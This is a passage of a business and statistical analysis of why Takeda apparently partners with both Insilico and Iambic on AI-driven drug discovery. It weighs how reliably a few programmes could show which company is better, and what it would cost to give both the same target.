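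Takeda could also be comparing the two companies. It will see how long each takes, how many molecules each has to make and whether its own laboratories can reproduce the results. But a few programmes would be weak evidence of which company is better. Suppose Insilico's true chance of producing a preclinical candidate from a target is 70% and Iambic's is 50%, and each gets three targets. Insilico would produce more candidates only about 54% of the time, and otherwise the two would tie or Iambic would produce more. The comparison would be even less reliable if one company had easier targets.

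The surest way to compare them would be to give both the same target, but that is expensive. Paul and colleagues put the chance of getting from a target to a PCC at 51%. At that rate, two independent attempts at one target have a 76% chance of producing at least one candidate, while two attempts at different targets produce an average of 1.02 candidates for about the same money. Takeda would therefore have good reason to duplicate the work only for a target it especially wanted.

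The structure models overlap more clearly, since NeuralPLexer and the jointly trained OpenFold3 do the same job. Using both may not be wasteful, because software is cheap to run compared with a drug programme, and a chemist can be more confident in a structure when two different models agree on it.

Takeda is most likely working with both Insilico and Iambic as a hedge, which also lets it compare the two to some extent. It may also have more targets than its own chemists can handle, in which case it would need extra suppliers even if it knew which one was best.
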